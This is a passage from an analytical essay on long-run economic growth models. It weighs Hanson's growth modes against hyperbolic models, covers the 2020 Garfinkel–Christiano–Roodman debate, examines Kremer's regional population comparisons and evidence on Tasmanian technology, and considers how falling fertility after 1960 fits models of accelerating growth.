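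He also refitted both models to data ending in 1900. The plain sum then predicted a 35-fold rise in output over the twentieth century, close to the 37-fold rise in his data. The CES version predicted only a 22-fold rise. Its industrial doubling time was almost exactly right, but its transition came forty years too late.

Roodman objects that, taken literally, the equation implies that every later revolution was already under way among our ape-like ancestors and merely took time to become noticeable. The arithmetic supports him. If the industrial mode in the plain sum produced about $1 trillion in 1903 and doubled every 15 years, it produced less than a dollar a year before about 1300. Hanson suggests a more plausible reading, in which a faster mode becomes possible only once the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. But his equation has no such threshold, because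 each term depends only on the date.

### Extrapolating to the next mode

To forecast, Hanson assumed that future transitions will resemble past ones. In the CES version, farming grew about 246 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 144 times as fast as farming. He took a third ratio from biology. The largest animal brains doubled in size about every 34 million years, and hunting grew about 150 times as fast. Dividing the industrial doubling time of 6.3 years by each of these three ratios gives a next doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

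Hanson calls this estimate remarkably precise, but the precision comes from having so few cases. Brain size doesn't measure production, so only two ratios remain. If the logarithms of such ratios are normally distributed, two observations give a 95% prediction range of roughly one hour to twelve years for the next doubling time, which includes the possibility that the next growth mode is slower than the present one.

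The forecast also depends on the version of the model. The plain sum fits almost as well with the same number of constants, but its four past speed-ups imply a next doubling time of 0.05 to 4 years. Hanson gave a range of one month to four years when he announced his first results in *Long-Run Growth Trends* in June 1998.

The date of the next transition is even less certain. In the CES version, the next mode would have arrived in 1976 or 1996 if the industrial mode lasted for as many doublings of world output as hunting or farming did. Counting only doublings of the industrial term moves the date to 2067 or 2075. Hanson gives no strong reason to prefer one count over the other, but both dates from the first count have passed without a transition.

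Despite these problems, the model of jumps implies no calmer a future than the hyperbola does. Suppose each mode lasts for eight doublings and its successor grows 150 times faster. A mode that doubles every 6.3 years lasts 50 years, the next lasts four months, and the one after that lasts less than a day. Roodman points out that such a sequence ends in a singularity, even though growth within each mode is exponential.

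In Hanson's model, world output grew about 480-fold under hunting before growth became 246 times faster. A hyperbola would need a scale exponent, B, of ln 246/ln 480, or 0.89, to match that speedup over the same rise in output. The move from farming to industry gives 0.94. Roodman's fitted curve has a B of 0.55, so growth accelerates with output at least as steeply across Hanson's steps as it does on that curve. The two models differ mainly in how growth behaves between the steps.

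### A theory of one transition

Hanson's equation describes jumps without explaining them. Hansen and Prescott (1998), in *Malthus to Solow*, a paper published in its final form in 2002, explain one jump with two ways of producing the same good. Family farms use capital K, labor L and land Z, while factories use only capital and labor:

farm output = A_f·K^p·L^q·Z^(1−p−q)

factory output = A_s·K^θ·L^(1−θ)

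Technology improves at a constant rate in both. At first, factories are too unproductive to cover their costs, so everyone farms. As in Kremer's theory, better farming leads to more people at the same standard of living. Factories become profitable when

A_s > (r/θ)^θ · (w/(1−θ))^(1−θ)

where w is the wage and r the rental price of capital. The right side measures the cost of the capital and labor that a factory needs. In the farming economy, population growth keeps w and r constant, so the right side stays fixed while A_s keeps rising. If factory technology starts at a tenth of the required level and improves by 0.5% a year, it crosses the threshold after about 460 years. Labor and capital then move into factories, land matters less and less, and income per person begins to grow.

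In this model, the transition is inevitable and needs no change in preferences, policy or the pace of invention. Anyone extrapolating income per person from before the threshold would not predict it.

English history fits the outline. Hansen and Prescott show that real wages in 1264 equaled their 1750 to 1800 average. Wages rose more than 50% above normal in the century after 1410, when population was about a third below trend following the Black Death. Output per hour then rose 22-fold between 1780 and 1989. In the United States, the value of farmland fell from 88% of annual output in 1870 to 9% in 1990.

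The assumption of constant technological progress fits less well. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2023) estimate that English productivity did not grow in the early part of their data, which begin in 1250, then grew 3% a decade from 1600 to 1760 and 6% a decade from 1770 to 1860. But they attribute much of the faster growth in output during the Industrial Revolution to a decline in land's share of production, which supports Hansen and Prescott's mechanism. England seems to have had both a shift away from land and faster technological progress, and Hansen and Prescott's model explains only the shift.

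### The exchange of 2020

Ben Garfinkel's case for a one-off transition led to the most detailed debate on the question, in the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* Garfinkel estimated B from population data between 10,000 BCE and 1700. His confidence interval ran from about −0.2 to 0.5, so the data could not rule out plain exponential growth, for which B is zero. Giving longer periods more weight raised the estimate of B above zero, mostly because of a single observation covering 10,000 to 5000 BCE. Without that observation, B was not clearly positive until around the Industrial Revolution.

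He also showed why a positive B for the whole record is weak evidence of continuous acceleration. If there had been no growth before 1700 and steady 2% growth afterward, the growth rate would have changed only once. A regression of growth on size would still find a B significantly above zero, because the economy was larger in the period when it grew faster.

Garfinkel leaned toward a jump partly because most of the prominent economic historians he had read did. He also found it hard to believe that one equation with constant parameters could describe both farming and industrial economies, since farming societies got nearly all their energy from plants and animals, and organized research contributed almost nothing to their growth.

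Paul Christiano replied that three exponentials have many more parameters than a hyperbola with random shocks, so they ought to fit much better, but he thought they fit the period after 1500 terribly because growth kept accelerating in the centuries with the best data. He also thought Garfinkel was applying uneven standards, since people consider three exponentials because of a traditional belief in two great revolutions, and that belief relies on the same kind of guesswork that Garfinkel criticized in the population figures.

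Garfinkel answered that new methods spread unevenly between countries, so a real transition would be messy and growth after 1500 need not look like a sum of exponentials. The period was also unusual because American crops such as maize and potatoes arrived in the Old World. He favored an alternative to the hyperbola that was looser than Hanson's model. He suspected that growth within each era was irregular but stayed below a rough ceiling, which rose when the era ended.

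This reply defends the idea of jumps but makes it hard to test. Christiano made a similar point about the seven differences Garfinkel had listed between farming and industrial economies, which included education, energy, transport and political institutions. He argued that seven separate causes should produce gradual change unless something made them all shift together. Garfinkel replied that historians do trace chains of causes. In Robert Allen's account, for instance, trade raised English wages, and high wages together with cheap coal made it worthwhile to invent labor-saving machines.

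Roodman mostly sided with Christiano. Garfinkel accepted his point that the question is whether B exceeds zero, not whether it equals 1. Roodman also asked what it means for a model to fit better. Suppose someone proposes that

output = f(t) + e

where e is whatever the curve f fails to explain. Without any restriction on e, every curve fits perfectly, including one shaped like the Manhattan skyline. A comparison becomes meaningful only when each model specifies how its errors should behave, for example that they are independent and average zero. A wrong curve then gives itself away, typically by being too low for many observations in a row.

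Roodman's own model has this flaw, since it underpredicts output throughout the nineteenth century. He granted that growth may well be episodic and saw a significant possibility that all the episodes are in the past. He had not seen a simple theory in which an economy's current state determines when the next episode comes. Hansen and Prescott's model only partly provides one, because its technology improves as time passes, whatever the state of the economy.

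### Why the data cannot settle it

Comparing the models' likelihoods makes the dispute about parameters more exact. A model's likelihood is the probability it assigns to the observed data. Extra parameters can only raise a model's best likelihood, so statisticians subtract a penalty for them.

Suppose we have growth rates for twelve periods. A smooth model, g = s·y^B, has two parameters. A model with two jumps has five, namely three growth rates and two dates. If the jumps reduce the total squared error by 40% and the errors are normal and independent, the logarithm of the likelihood rises by

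(12/2) · ln(1/0.6) ≈ 3.1

The Akaike criterion, a common rule, subtracts 1 for each parameter, so the three extra parameters lower the jump model's score by 3 and the models practically tie. A stricter rule, the Bayesian information criterion, subtracts half the logarithm of the number of observations for each parameter, or 3.7 for the extra three, so the smooth model scores higher. With 48 observations and the same 40% reduction, the gain would be about 12, and the jump model would score higher under either rule.

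By this standard, Hanson's model fits well enough to justify its extra parameters. His plain sum has eight constants and a hyperbola has at most three, which adds a penalty of about 10 at most, while reducing the average error from 10% to 1.8% over 54 observations raises the log-likelihood by about 93 units. However, this calculation assumes independent errors, and Hanson reports waves in the errors lasting 500 to 1,500 years. Many of the observations are also interpolations or guesses, so there are far fewer than 54 independent pieces of evidence. Hanson also compared his model with a hyperbola that was a fixed curve against time, which is easier to beat than a model with accumulating shocks like Roodman's.

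Better statistics would not remove the difficulty, because each model can produce data that the other fits. In Garfinkel's example, a single jump produces a positive B. Christiano generated histories from smooth models with random shocks and found that two unrelated curves spliced together fitted them well. A burst of growth in a simulated history looks like a revolution, even though the underlying process has not changed.

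Researchers who find jumps place them at different dates. In Hanson's plain sum, new modes take over in 1730 and 1903. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, finds breaks in productivity around 1650, 1830 and 1930. In his model, productivity rises by a constant amount each year between breaks, so its percentage growth slowly falls. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, find that US data support growth by constant amounts over growth by constant percentages. These studies measure different things, but their dates should agree more closely if history contained a few sharp and obvious jumps.

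The economic historian Anton Howes, who joined the discussion of Garfinkel's essay, gave a reason why the distinction may partly depend on scale. Each innovation, such as the tractor, gives a large boost to its first users and smaller ones to later users until everyone has adopted it. The closer together these boosts come, the more growth looks smooth rather than like a series of jumps.

### Whether another jump is likely

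If growth has jumped twice, it could jump again. Garfinkel thought that the two past jumps alone would suggest a better than even chance of at least one more at some point. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* argues that a series of growth modes would still leave a good chance of explosive growth this century, though it describes Hanson's extrapolation as only a best guess. Hansen and Prescott's model settles into steady growth only because it has no third technology. A technology that needed little labor could cause another transition, as factories did by needing little land, but the model doesn't predict whether or when one will appear.

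Davidson also considers an argument from ignorance: if economists do not understand why growth changed in the past, they cannot rule out explosive growth in the future. Christiano argued similarly in the 2020 exchange that the more unexplained complications Garfinkel added to his account of history, the closer one comes to saying that growth sometimes accelerates and might do so soon.

The argument is a good reason not to be certain that growth will stay near its present rate. It is a much weaker basis for estimating probabilities, because the estimate depends on how one counts opportunities for a jump. On Roodman's figures, GWP has doubled about 15 times since 10,000 BCE, so two jumps is a rate of about 13% per doubling. At 3.6% growth, the economy will double nearly four times by 2100, which gives a 40% chance of another jump. If one counts by years instead, two jumps in 12,000 years is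 one every 6,000 years, which gives a chance of about 1% by 2100.

Counting by doublings makes sense if, as Hanson suggested, larger economies have more chances to discover new ways of growing, but whether growth depends on size is much of what is in dispute. Someone who cannot rule out a jump also cannot rule out stagnation or collapse. Neither way of counting predicts how large the next jump would be. A doubling of the growth rate would count as a jump but leave the world economy growing at about 7% a year, far below the 30% that Davidson calls explosive.

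## Comparisons between regions

World history provides only one series to fit, and population, technology and much else grew together in it. Kremer's regressions on that series therefore cannot show that population caused the acceleration. Regions without contact offer a better test, because each had its own feedback between population and ideas, and both should have grown faster where there were more people.

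Countries that exchange ideas are not separate tests of whether a larger population speeds up growth. Kremer gives the example of Belgium, which has fewer people than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) but is much richer because it can use technology invented anywhere. The same problem weakens his separate regressions for Europe, China and India since 200 BCE. Growth rises with population in all three, but inventions moved between them, so the three results are not independent evidence.

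### Five regions cut off by the sea

When the ice age ended around 10,000 BCE, rising seas flooded the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania. Kremer had no population figures for the regions at that time, so he assumed that all five began with the same population density. Their initial populations were then proportional to their land areas, so if more people produce more ideas, larger regions should have had more advanced technology by 1500.

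The Old World was the most technologically advanced region, followed by the Americas, which had farming, cities and elaborate calendars. Mainland Australians were hunter-gatherers, and Tasmanians lacked several mainland tools, including the boomerang and the spear-thrower. The people of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them.

There are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways to rank five regions. If technology were unrelated to area, each ranking would be equally likely, so the chance of a perfect match would be one in 120. Flinders Island is a doubtful case. It originally had only about 200 people, according to the geographer Jared Diamond in *How to Get Rich*, and a group that small could have died out through bad luck. Without Flinders Island, four regions remain and the chance is one in 24.

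These odds also depend on which regions the comparison includes. Rising seas separated New Guinea from Australia too. New Guinea is a tenth of Australia's size, yet its people were farming thousands of years before Europeans arrived. If it were included, the ranking would no longer be perfect, though its people had some contact with their neighbors, which is a reason to leave it out.

Kremer also used his theory to predict population densities. If population grows at a rate of k times its level, a region with land area T and initial density d₀ has a density after t years of

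d = d₀ / (1 − k·t·d₀·T)

He set d₀ at 0.031 people per square kilometer and chose the k that gives the Old World its estimated density in 1500.

| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² in 1500, estimated | People per km² in 1500, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (used to set k) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

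Australia was about as sparsely populated as Tasmania despite being over 100 times larger. The formula accounts for this because neither had enough people for growth to speed up much. But it predicts less than a sixth of the estimated density for the Americas. Kremer suggests that the figure for 10,000 BCE may be too low and that sub-Saharan Africa had too little contact with the rest of the Old World to count as part of it. Changing both assumptions raises the prediction for the Americas to about 0.2.

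The fit for the Old World is also fragile. The chosen k adds 3.35 percentage points of annual growth per billion people, more than six times the 0.52 points in Kremer's world regression. With that k, the Old World's population in the model becomes infinite around 1573. The year 1500 is so close to that date that lowering k by 1% cuts the predicted density in 1500 from 4.85 to 1.9.

### Other advantages of large continents

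Larger regions had advantages other than population, so a low probability of a match by chance does not show that population was the cause. By Diamond's count, 13 of the 14 large mammals domesticated in ancient times came from Eurasia and North Africa, one came from South America and none came from Australia. Eurasia also stretches from east to west, so crops could spread across it without leaving the climate they were suited to. In the Americas, which run from north to south, crops had to cross the tropics to spread between the temperate regions. *Biogeography and Economic Development* (2002) presents a geographic account of early development alongside Kremer's.

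Each of these differences puts the Old World ahead of the Americas, and domestic animals also put the Americas ahead of Australia, so the ranking cannot separate their effects from the effect of population. Diamond argues in *Jared Diamond Talk* that the number of societies matters too, because societies differ in their openness to new things and an invention is more likely to catch on somewhere on a continent with many societies.

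Mainland Australia and Tasmania make a cleaner comparison, because their people started with similar tools and wild species when the sea divided them. Their climates differed, though, and archaeologists disagree about how far their technology diverged.

### Lost skills in Tasmania

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, argued that over about 8,000 years Tasmanians lost several useful technologies, probably including bone tools, warm clothing, nets and barbed spears. He attributed this to their isolated population of about 4,000 being too small to preserve difficult skills.

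In his model, learners copy the most skilled person in the previous generation. Most do worse than their teacher, but a few do better, and a larger group is more likely to include someone exceptional. Average skill in each generation changes by

−α + β·(0.577 + ln N)

where N is the number of learners, α measures how far a typical learner falls short, and β measures how much learners vary. Skill improves only if N exceeds e^(α/β − 0.577). If α is nine times β, this threshold is about 4,500 people, slightly above Tasmania's population. If α is eight times β, it is 1,700, and if ten times, 12,400. The model can therefore predict either progress or decline in Tasmania, depending on a ratio that nobody has measured there.

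In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) objected that children in small societies learn mainly from their parents. If people copied only their parents, or only the most common behavior, a larger population would not raise skill. In *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied that the original model already allowed for learning from parents. If learners copy the best person only part of the time, skill changes more slowly but the threshold stays the same. They added that people often learn first from parents and later from experts, as when young Aka men in Central Africa learn from great elephant hunters.

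The evidence for a decline is weaker than the theory. Henrich contrasted about 24 Tasmanian tools with hundreds on the mainland. Collard, Vaesen and colleagues (2016), in *The empirical case against the “demographic turn” in Palaeolithic archaeology*, traced the mainland figure to a rough combined total for several peoples. They compared the tools that five individual peoples used to get food:

| People | Tools | Tool parts |
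|---|---|---|
| Tasmanians | 11 | 15 |
| Tiwi | 11 | 14 |
| Groote Eylandt | 13 | 32 |
| Pitapita | 15 | 63 |
| Arrernte | 16 | 42 |

They also found that bone points were the only tools Tasmanians definitely stopped making. Bone points were easier to make than the bark canoes and woven baskets that Tasmanians still produced when Europeans arrived, so Tasmanians probably didn't stop because they lost the skill. They may have stopped needing bone points, perhaps because they made less clothing.

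This is a good case against a dramatic collapse, but the table is not evidence against an effect of isolation. The Tiwi and the people of Groote Eylandt also live on islands, and all three island peoples had fewer tools than the two mainland peoples. Five peoples are too few to settle whether isolation mattered, and the two mainland peoples lived in dry country, where a greater risk of hunger may have required more specialized tools.

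### Counting tools elsewhere

*Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, by the anthropologists Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd, compares fishing gear from ten Pacific island groups. Kline and Boyd counted each group's tools and the working parts in each tool. In an example from the science writer Matt Ridley, a stick for prying clams off a reef has one part and a bamboo crab trap with a baited lever has 16. Larger populations had more tools and more parts per tool, even after the researchers allowed for the risk of food shortages and for how thoroughly ethnographers had studied each group.

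Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, found the same pattern among 40 farming and herding peoples on several continents. Population accounted for 27% of the variation in the number of tools and 39% of the variation in the number of tool parts. It remained the only significant predictor when they added rainfall and temperature to the analysis.

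Studies of hunter-gatherers gave different results. The 2016 review by Collard and colleagues lists eight tests that compared population with at least one other explanation:

| Sample | Link with population size |
|---|---|
| 10 Pacific island groups | Yes |
| 40 farming and herding peoples | Yes |
| 20 hunter-gatherer groups worldwide (two analyses) | No |
| 85 hunter-gatherer groups in western North America | No |
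| 49 hunter-gatherer groups on several continents | None after allowing for risk and mobility |
| Spear and arrow points in Texas, 13,000 to 400 years ago | No |
| Fishing methods in California, about 950 to 700 years ago | Economic explanation fits better |

In most of the hunter-gatherer studies, environmental risk predicted technology better than population did. Inuit groups of a few hundred people kept complex tools, according to *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity*.

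Henrich and colleagues answer that the relevant population is everyone who shares ideas, which a census of one group does not measure. In the North American data, nine Shoshone groups count as separate populations, although Shoshone groups intermarried and held rituals together. Groups across California also traded using shell money. Henrich and colleagues add that several of the negative studies use the same or very similar data, so they amount to fewer than six independent tests.

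Rough census figures might explain why population failed to predict tools among hunter-gatherers, but equally rough figures did predict them among farmers. One possible reason is the range of population sizes, since the largest hunter-gatherer group in the worldwide sample of 20 had about 12,000 people, while many farming peoples were far larger. Collard and colleagues suggest that population may matter only above some threshold.

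The positive correlation between population and technology could arise even if larger populations invented nothing extra, because better tools can feed more people. Kremer avoided this problem by using land area, which technology cannot change.

Laboratory experiments also avoid this problem, since researchers choose the group sizes. Henrich and colleagues cite several in which larger groups became better at tasks such as tying knots and solving jigsaw puzzles. However, in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, paper planes improved over successive generations when each participant could learn from one earlier maker, but not from two or four. The extra examples may have overloaded participants' memories. These experiments show that group size can affect learning, but they are too short to show how strongly it affected invention over thousands of years.

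### From technology to population

In the other half of the feedback loop, better technology increases population. If extra food led to more people, regions with better technology should have become more crowded without becoming richer. Comparisons across countries before 1500 fit this prediction, since places with more productive land or an earlier start in farming had denser populations but not clearly higher incomes.

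The evidence on density is stronger than the evidence on income, but both depend on questionable figures. The densities come largely from McEvedy and Jones's atlas, which contains guesses based on economic conditions. Income estimates before 1500 exist for few countries, and many assume that people lived near subsistence, so similar estimates are weak evidence that incomes were similar.

England has better records, which Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson used to measure both productivity and how strongly population growth pulled wages back down. They found the effect weak enough for wages to stay away from subsistence for long periods. Kremer's simplest model, which assumes that population adjusts at once, is therefore wrong over decades or even a century, though it may still be a reasonable approximation over millennia.

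Their estimates show no productivity growth from 1250 to 1600 and growth of 3% a decade from then until 1760, which is harder to reconcile with a smooth link between population and ideas. In Kremer's data, Europe averaged about 76 million people between 1250 and 1600 and 117 million between 1600 and 1760. If the growth of ideas were proportional to population, productivity should have grown by about 2% a decade in the earlier period, enough to double by 1600. Using world population gives almost the same answer, and assuming that ideas get harder to find makes the mismatch worse.

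England is only one country and could have begun adopting foreign ideas more quickly around 1600, but then its growth would have depended on something besides the number of potential inventors. Population can also grow without new inventions, for instance when farmers settle empty land. After reading about the history of agriculture, Garfinkel concluded in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that Kremer's model probably overstates the role of innovation in premodern growth.

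### Why the regions do not give a scale exponent

The regional evidence gives some support to both halves of the loop, but very little information about how sharply growth should rise with size. Kremer's density formula assumes a scale exponent, B, of 1. If B can vary and every region still starts at the same density, the estimates for the Old World and the Americas imply a B of about 0.4. But with that value, the formula predicts three times the estimated density for Australia. The result also depends heavily on the figure of 14 million people in the Americas, which is at the low end of published estimates. With 50 million, B falls to about 0.2.

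The toolkit studies cannot provide the number either, because they compare how many tools groups had at one time, not how fast technology was improving. Doubling the number of tools also doesn't necessarily double output.

Even the theory behind those studies does not imply an explosion. In Henrich's model, each doubling of population adds the same fixed amount to the change in skill per generation. If skill stands for the logarithm of technology, and population rises as a power of technology, growth is double exponential, as in Ronald Lee's model, and has no explosion date. If skill stands for technology itself, growth is even slower. Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2009), in *Cultural Innovations and Demographic Change*, also accept that population and technology reinforce each other, but expect this feedback to lead to a stable growth path.

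## The slowdown after 1960 and models that account for it

For most of history, more output led to more people. This has stopped being true in one country after another. World population growth peaked at about 2.1% a year in 1962. It had fallen to roughly 1.2% by the start of this century and to 0.8% in the year to October 2025, according to the UN figures in DataReportal's *Digital 2026*.

Birth rates have also fallen by about half. UN figures cited by Roodman put the average number of children per woman at 4.97 at the rates of 1950 to 1955 and 2.47 at the rates of 2015 to 2020. For 2026, the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick estimate about 2.2 or lower, according to the Chinese news outlet 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026). That is close to the replacement level, the number of children per woman that keeps population constant in the long run.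 The replacement level is about 2.1 in countries where few people die young and slightly higher for the world as a whole. The two economists caution against naming 2026 as the exact year fertility falls below replacement, because the margin of error in birth statistics can exceed the few hundredths of a child that separate the estimates (*Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time*).

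Population keeps growing for decades after fertility falls to replacement, because many young people have yet to become parents. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect a peak of 9 billion in 2056. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* projects a peak of 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and gives an 80% chance that population will peak this century, up from about 30% a decade earlier.

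Growth in gross world product (GWP) slowed less, and less steadily. In Maddison's data, GWP grew by about 5% a year in the 1960s, 3.8% in the 1970s and 3.1% in both the 1980s and 1990s. Growth recovered to 3.7% a year from 2000 to 2019. GWP rose nearly ninefold between 1960 and 2019. An increase of that size should have more than tripled the growth rate, given Roodman's scale exponent, B, of 0.55. Instead, growth fell from 4.7% a year in the 1950s to 3.6% in the 2010s. Slower population growth accounts for 0.7 percentage points of that decline, and slower growth in income per person accounts for the other 0.4.

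### Why the break has two dates

Davidson dates the break to about 1880 in rich countries, where birth rates began to fall even though incomes were still rising. *Population, Technology, and Growth* (Galor and Weil 1997, final version 2000) gives figures for Europe. Fertility peaked in England and Wales in 1871 and in Germany in 1875. Annual births per thousand English women aged 15 to 44 then fell from 154 in the 1870s to 109 in the first decade of the twentieth century. Average schooling in England and Wales rose from 2.3 years for people born around 1803 to 9.1 years for those born around 1900.

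World population growth began to slow much later, in the 1960s, because most people lived in poorer countries. Imported medicine and public health measures cut death rates there while birth rates were still high, so population grew faster than it ever had in Europe. World growth kept rising until falling births in these countries began to outweigh falling deaths. Delventhal and coauthors (2024) compiled birth and death rates for 186 countries over more than 250 years. They found that nearly every country has completed the transition to low birth and death rates or is going through it, and that later transitions have been faster.

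Another reason GWP growth slowed late is that it includes growth in countries catching up with the richest ones. Japan's rapid postwar growth, for example, slowed as the country's income approached Western levels.

Davidson argues that growth should have stopped accelerating soon after 1880, and that it did. Growth in American income per person fits this claim, but GWP growth more than doubled between the decades before the First World War and the 1950s. Using the earlier date for the countries that invent most new technology and the later one for the world is reasonable, but allowing two dates makes the theory easier to fit to the record.

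### Three models with falling fertility

Ronald Lee's 1988 model has a fixed supply of natural resources and two variables, population and technology. Kremer describes it as combining Malthus's view that higher incomes lead to more people with the economist Ester Boserup's argument that crowding forces people to adopt new methods. According to Roodman, population growth in the model slows as technology advances, which could explain the fall in fertility since the 1950s. Lee chose rough parameter values based on historical experience.

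The model's equations make it hard to get both the acceleration and the slowdown. The growth rates of population and technology depend on the logarithms of their levels, with fixed coefficients:

population growth rate = constant − b·ln(population) + c·ln(technology)

The model can produce a long acceleration followed by a slowdown only if c changes sign partway through. If c is positive and large enough to produce the historical acceleration, better technology never begins to reduce population growth, and if c is negative, technology reduces population growth from the start, so there is no long acceleration. Lee meant the model for an early stage of growth, in which technology can still overcome limits on resources.

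Roodman's simulated economy has a similar limitation. In his simulation, better technology reduces family size, but with an exponent of only −0.1. It also raises output, which supports more people, with an exponent of 1. On balance, technology increases population growth, so the simulation has no demographic transition.

Galor and Weil solve this problem by making parents choose between having more children and educating them better. Once income is high enough, parents in the model spend a fixed share of their time on children, so

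number of children = share of time for children / (basic time per child + schooling time per child)

Suppose each parent spends 30% of their time on children and an unschooled child takes 15%. Each parent then has two children. If schooling a child takes another 15%, each parent has one, and the population stays constant because every child in the model has a single parent.

In Galor and Weil's model, parents choose more schooling for their children when technology changes quickly, whatever their income. The idea comes from the economist Theodore Schultz. Children can learn all they need by watching their parents if farming methods stay the same for generations, but if methods keep changing, old habits become less useful and children benefit from being able to judge new methods.

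The process starts with population growth, which speeds up the generation of ideas until technology changes quickly enough to make schooling worthwhile. Educated children then speed up technological change further. At first population growth also rises, because families near subsistence use part of their extra income to raise more children. Once families are well above subsistence, faster technological change only increases schooling, and they have fewer children.

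The 1997 paper derives the qualitative pattern of this history but does not fit the model to data. Lagerlöf (2005), in *The Galor-Weil Model Revisited*, chose specific equations and numerical values in line with those of related models. Galor and Weil say that their account does not fully apply to countries developing today, which can import technology without a large population to invent it. This seriously limits the model's ability to explain the world slowdown, since most of the fall in births since 1960 has taken place in those countries.

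Charles Jones's *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, published in final form in 2001, links fertility to income instead. In the model, people have fewer children once they become rich enough. Roodman considers it the most thorough attempt to calibrate a model of this kind to history. Jones fitted a system of equations for technology and fertility to world population and income per person from 25,000 BCE onward. The simulation reproduces thousands of years of nearly constant living standards, followed by a sharp rise within two centuries.

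Jones's explanation combines the feedback between people and ideas with better institutions for promoting innovation, such as property rights. In his model, the share of people doing research rises around the Industrial Revolution. This change helps produce modern growth, but the population feedback does not generate it. After the transition, the model behaves much like a semi-endogenous model, in which steady growth requires a growing number of researchers.

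Jones wanted his simulation to match both the acceleration and the later fall in fertility, among other facts, so reproducing them cannot confirm the mechanism. Cervellati and Sunde (2013) ran a stricter test. They chose parameters to match Sweden before its transition and on its later path of steady growth, then simulated the whole period from the year 0 to 2000. They did not target the timing or speed of the transition, so the simulation could have got both wrong.

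### Whether one beta fits both periods

The demographic transition explains why higher output stopped leading to more people, but it does not fully explain why ideas stopped accelerating, because research effort kept growing. By Bloom and colleagues' measure, research effort in the United States has grown 4.3% a year, several times as fast as the population. Dividing that rate by beta, which measures how fast ideas get harder to find, gives the long-run growth rate of ideas. With the beta of 0.5 in Kremer's calibration, ideas would grow more than 8% a year. American productivity has grown far more slowly, which is why Bloom and colleagues estimated a beta of 3.1 in the 2020 version of their study.

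Roodman recalculated their figure for his own model, in which research uses up output rather than skilled labor. He therefore adjusted research spending for consumer prices instead of skilled wages. Wages rose faster than prices, so research effort grew faster on this measure, which raised beta to 4.0.

A high beta helps explain the modern record but makes the ancient acceleration harder to explain. When lambda is 1, the scale exponent in Kremer's formula is B = 1 − a·β, where a is land's share of production. The table gives B for three land shares and three values of beta.

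| Land's share | β = 0.5 (Kremer's calibration) | β = 3.1 (Bloom and colleagues) | β = 4.0 (Roodman's adjustment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| One fifth | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| One third | 0.83 | −0.03 | −0.33 |

With a beta of 3.1 and a land share of one third, growth would have slowed slightly as population rose. With a land share of one fifth, it would have accelerated, but less sharply than Roodman's estimates for population and GWP imply. Jones's 2001 simulation avoids this problem by setting phi, the effect of existing knowledge on discovery, at 0.5, which assumes that existing knowledge helps research much more than the later American data suggest. If lambda is 1, this gives a beta of 0.5, but the comparison with 3.1 is rough because the models may measure ideas on different scales.

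Roodman's reply is that his model explodes unless phi is below about −9, far below his estimate of −3.0 for the United States. But the threshold depends on the weight of natural resources, a, which he set at 0.1. With his other parameters, the condition for instability is

φ + (1 − a)(1 − φ) > 0

On his scale, β equals 1 − φ, so the left side simplifies to 1 − a·β, which is Kremer's formula for B. The threshold for φ is −9 if a is 0.1, −4 if a is one fifth, and −2 if a is one third. The estimate of −3.0 is below the threshold only when a is one third. Roodman's reply therefore holds for a small resource share but fails for the share Kremer used.

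A related calculation shows what happens once population no longer responds to output. Suppose research takes a fixed share of output, capital grows in line with output, and the labor force is constant. With α as capital's exponent, output is proportional to A^(1/(1−α)), where A is technology. The growth rate of ideas is then proportional to

A^(1/(1−α) − β)

If α is 0.3, growth accelerates only when β is below about 1.4. The theory can therefore explain both the earlier acceleration and its end if β lies between 1.4 and 1/a, where a is land's share. Roodman's value of 4.0 meets this condition when land's share is below a quarter. This match is some evidence for the theory because the estimate of β comes from American research data rather than ancient population figures.

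The match is worse when it must also reproduce the speed of the acceleration. Roodman's exponent for population is 0.56, which would require land's share to be 11% with a beta of 4.0, or 14% with a beta of 3.1. Both shares are low for economies in which most people farmed.

Beta may also have been lower in the past, or the modern estimate may be too high. Some of the recorded growth in research could reflect companies setting up laboratories for work that mechanics and managers once did informally. If half the measured growth in effort were relabeling, beta would fall to about 1.6, and B would be nearly 0.5 even with a land share of one third. No one has measured informal invention in earlier centuries, so this possibility keeps the theory viable but adds no evidence for it.

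Jones's growth accounting is also evidence against reading the steady American trend as the theory's normal outcome. It attributes only about a fifth of American growth since 1950 to population growth. In an earlier version, from 2002, he attributed about 80% of growth from 1950 to 1993 to rising schooling and research intensity. Neither can rise forever, so the theory predicts slower growth.

### Evidence on the fertility mechanism

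Davidson sees the slowdown as confirmation that the accelerating models' "predictions can only be trusted when population is accumulable", meaning when more output leads to more people. The slowdown would be stronger evidence for this if the models had specified the condition in advance. Von Foerster and colleagues, writing in 1960, did not predict the fall in births. Lee, Kremer, Galor and Weil, and Jones all wrote after world population growth had peaked, when modelers could add a mechanism to fit a slowdown they already knew about.

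Evidence from outside the growth models supports the mechanism. Demographers had documented the decline in European births before anyone fitted a hyperbola to world population, and Delventhal's data show the same change in nearly every country. This evidence establishes that richer societies have fewer children, but not why.

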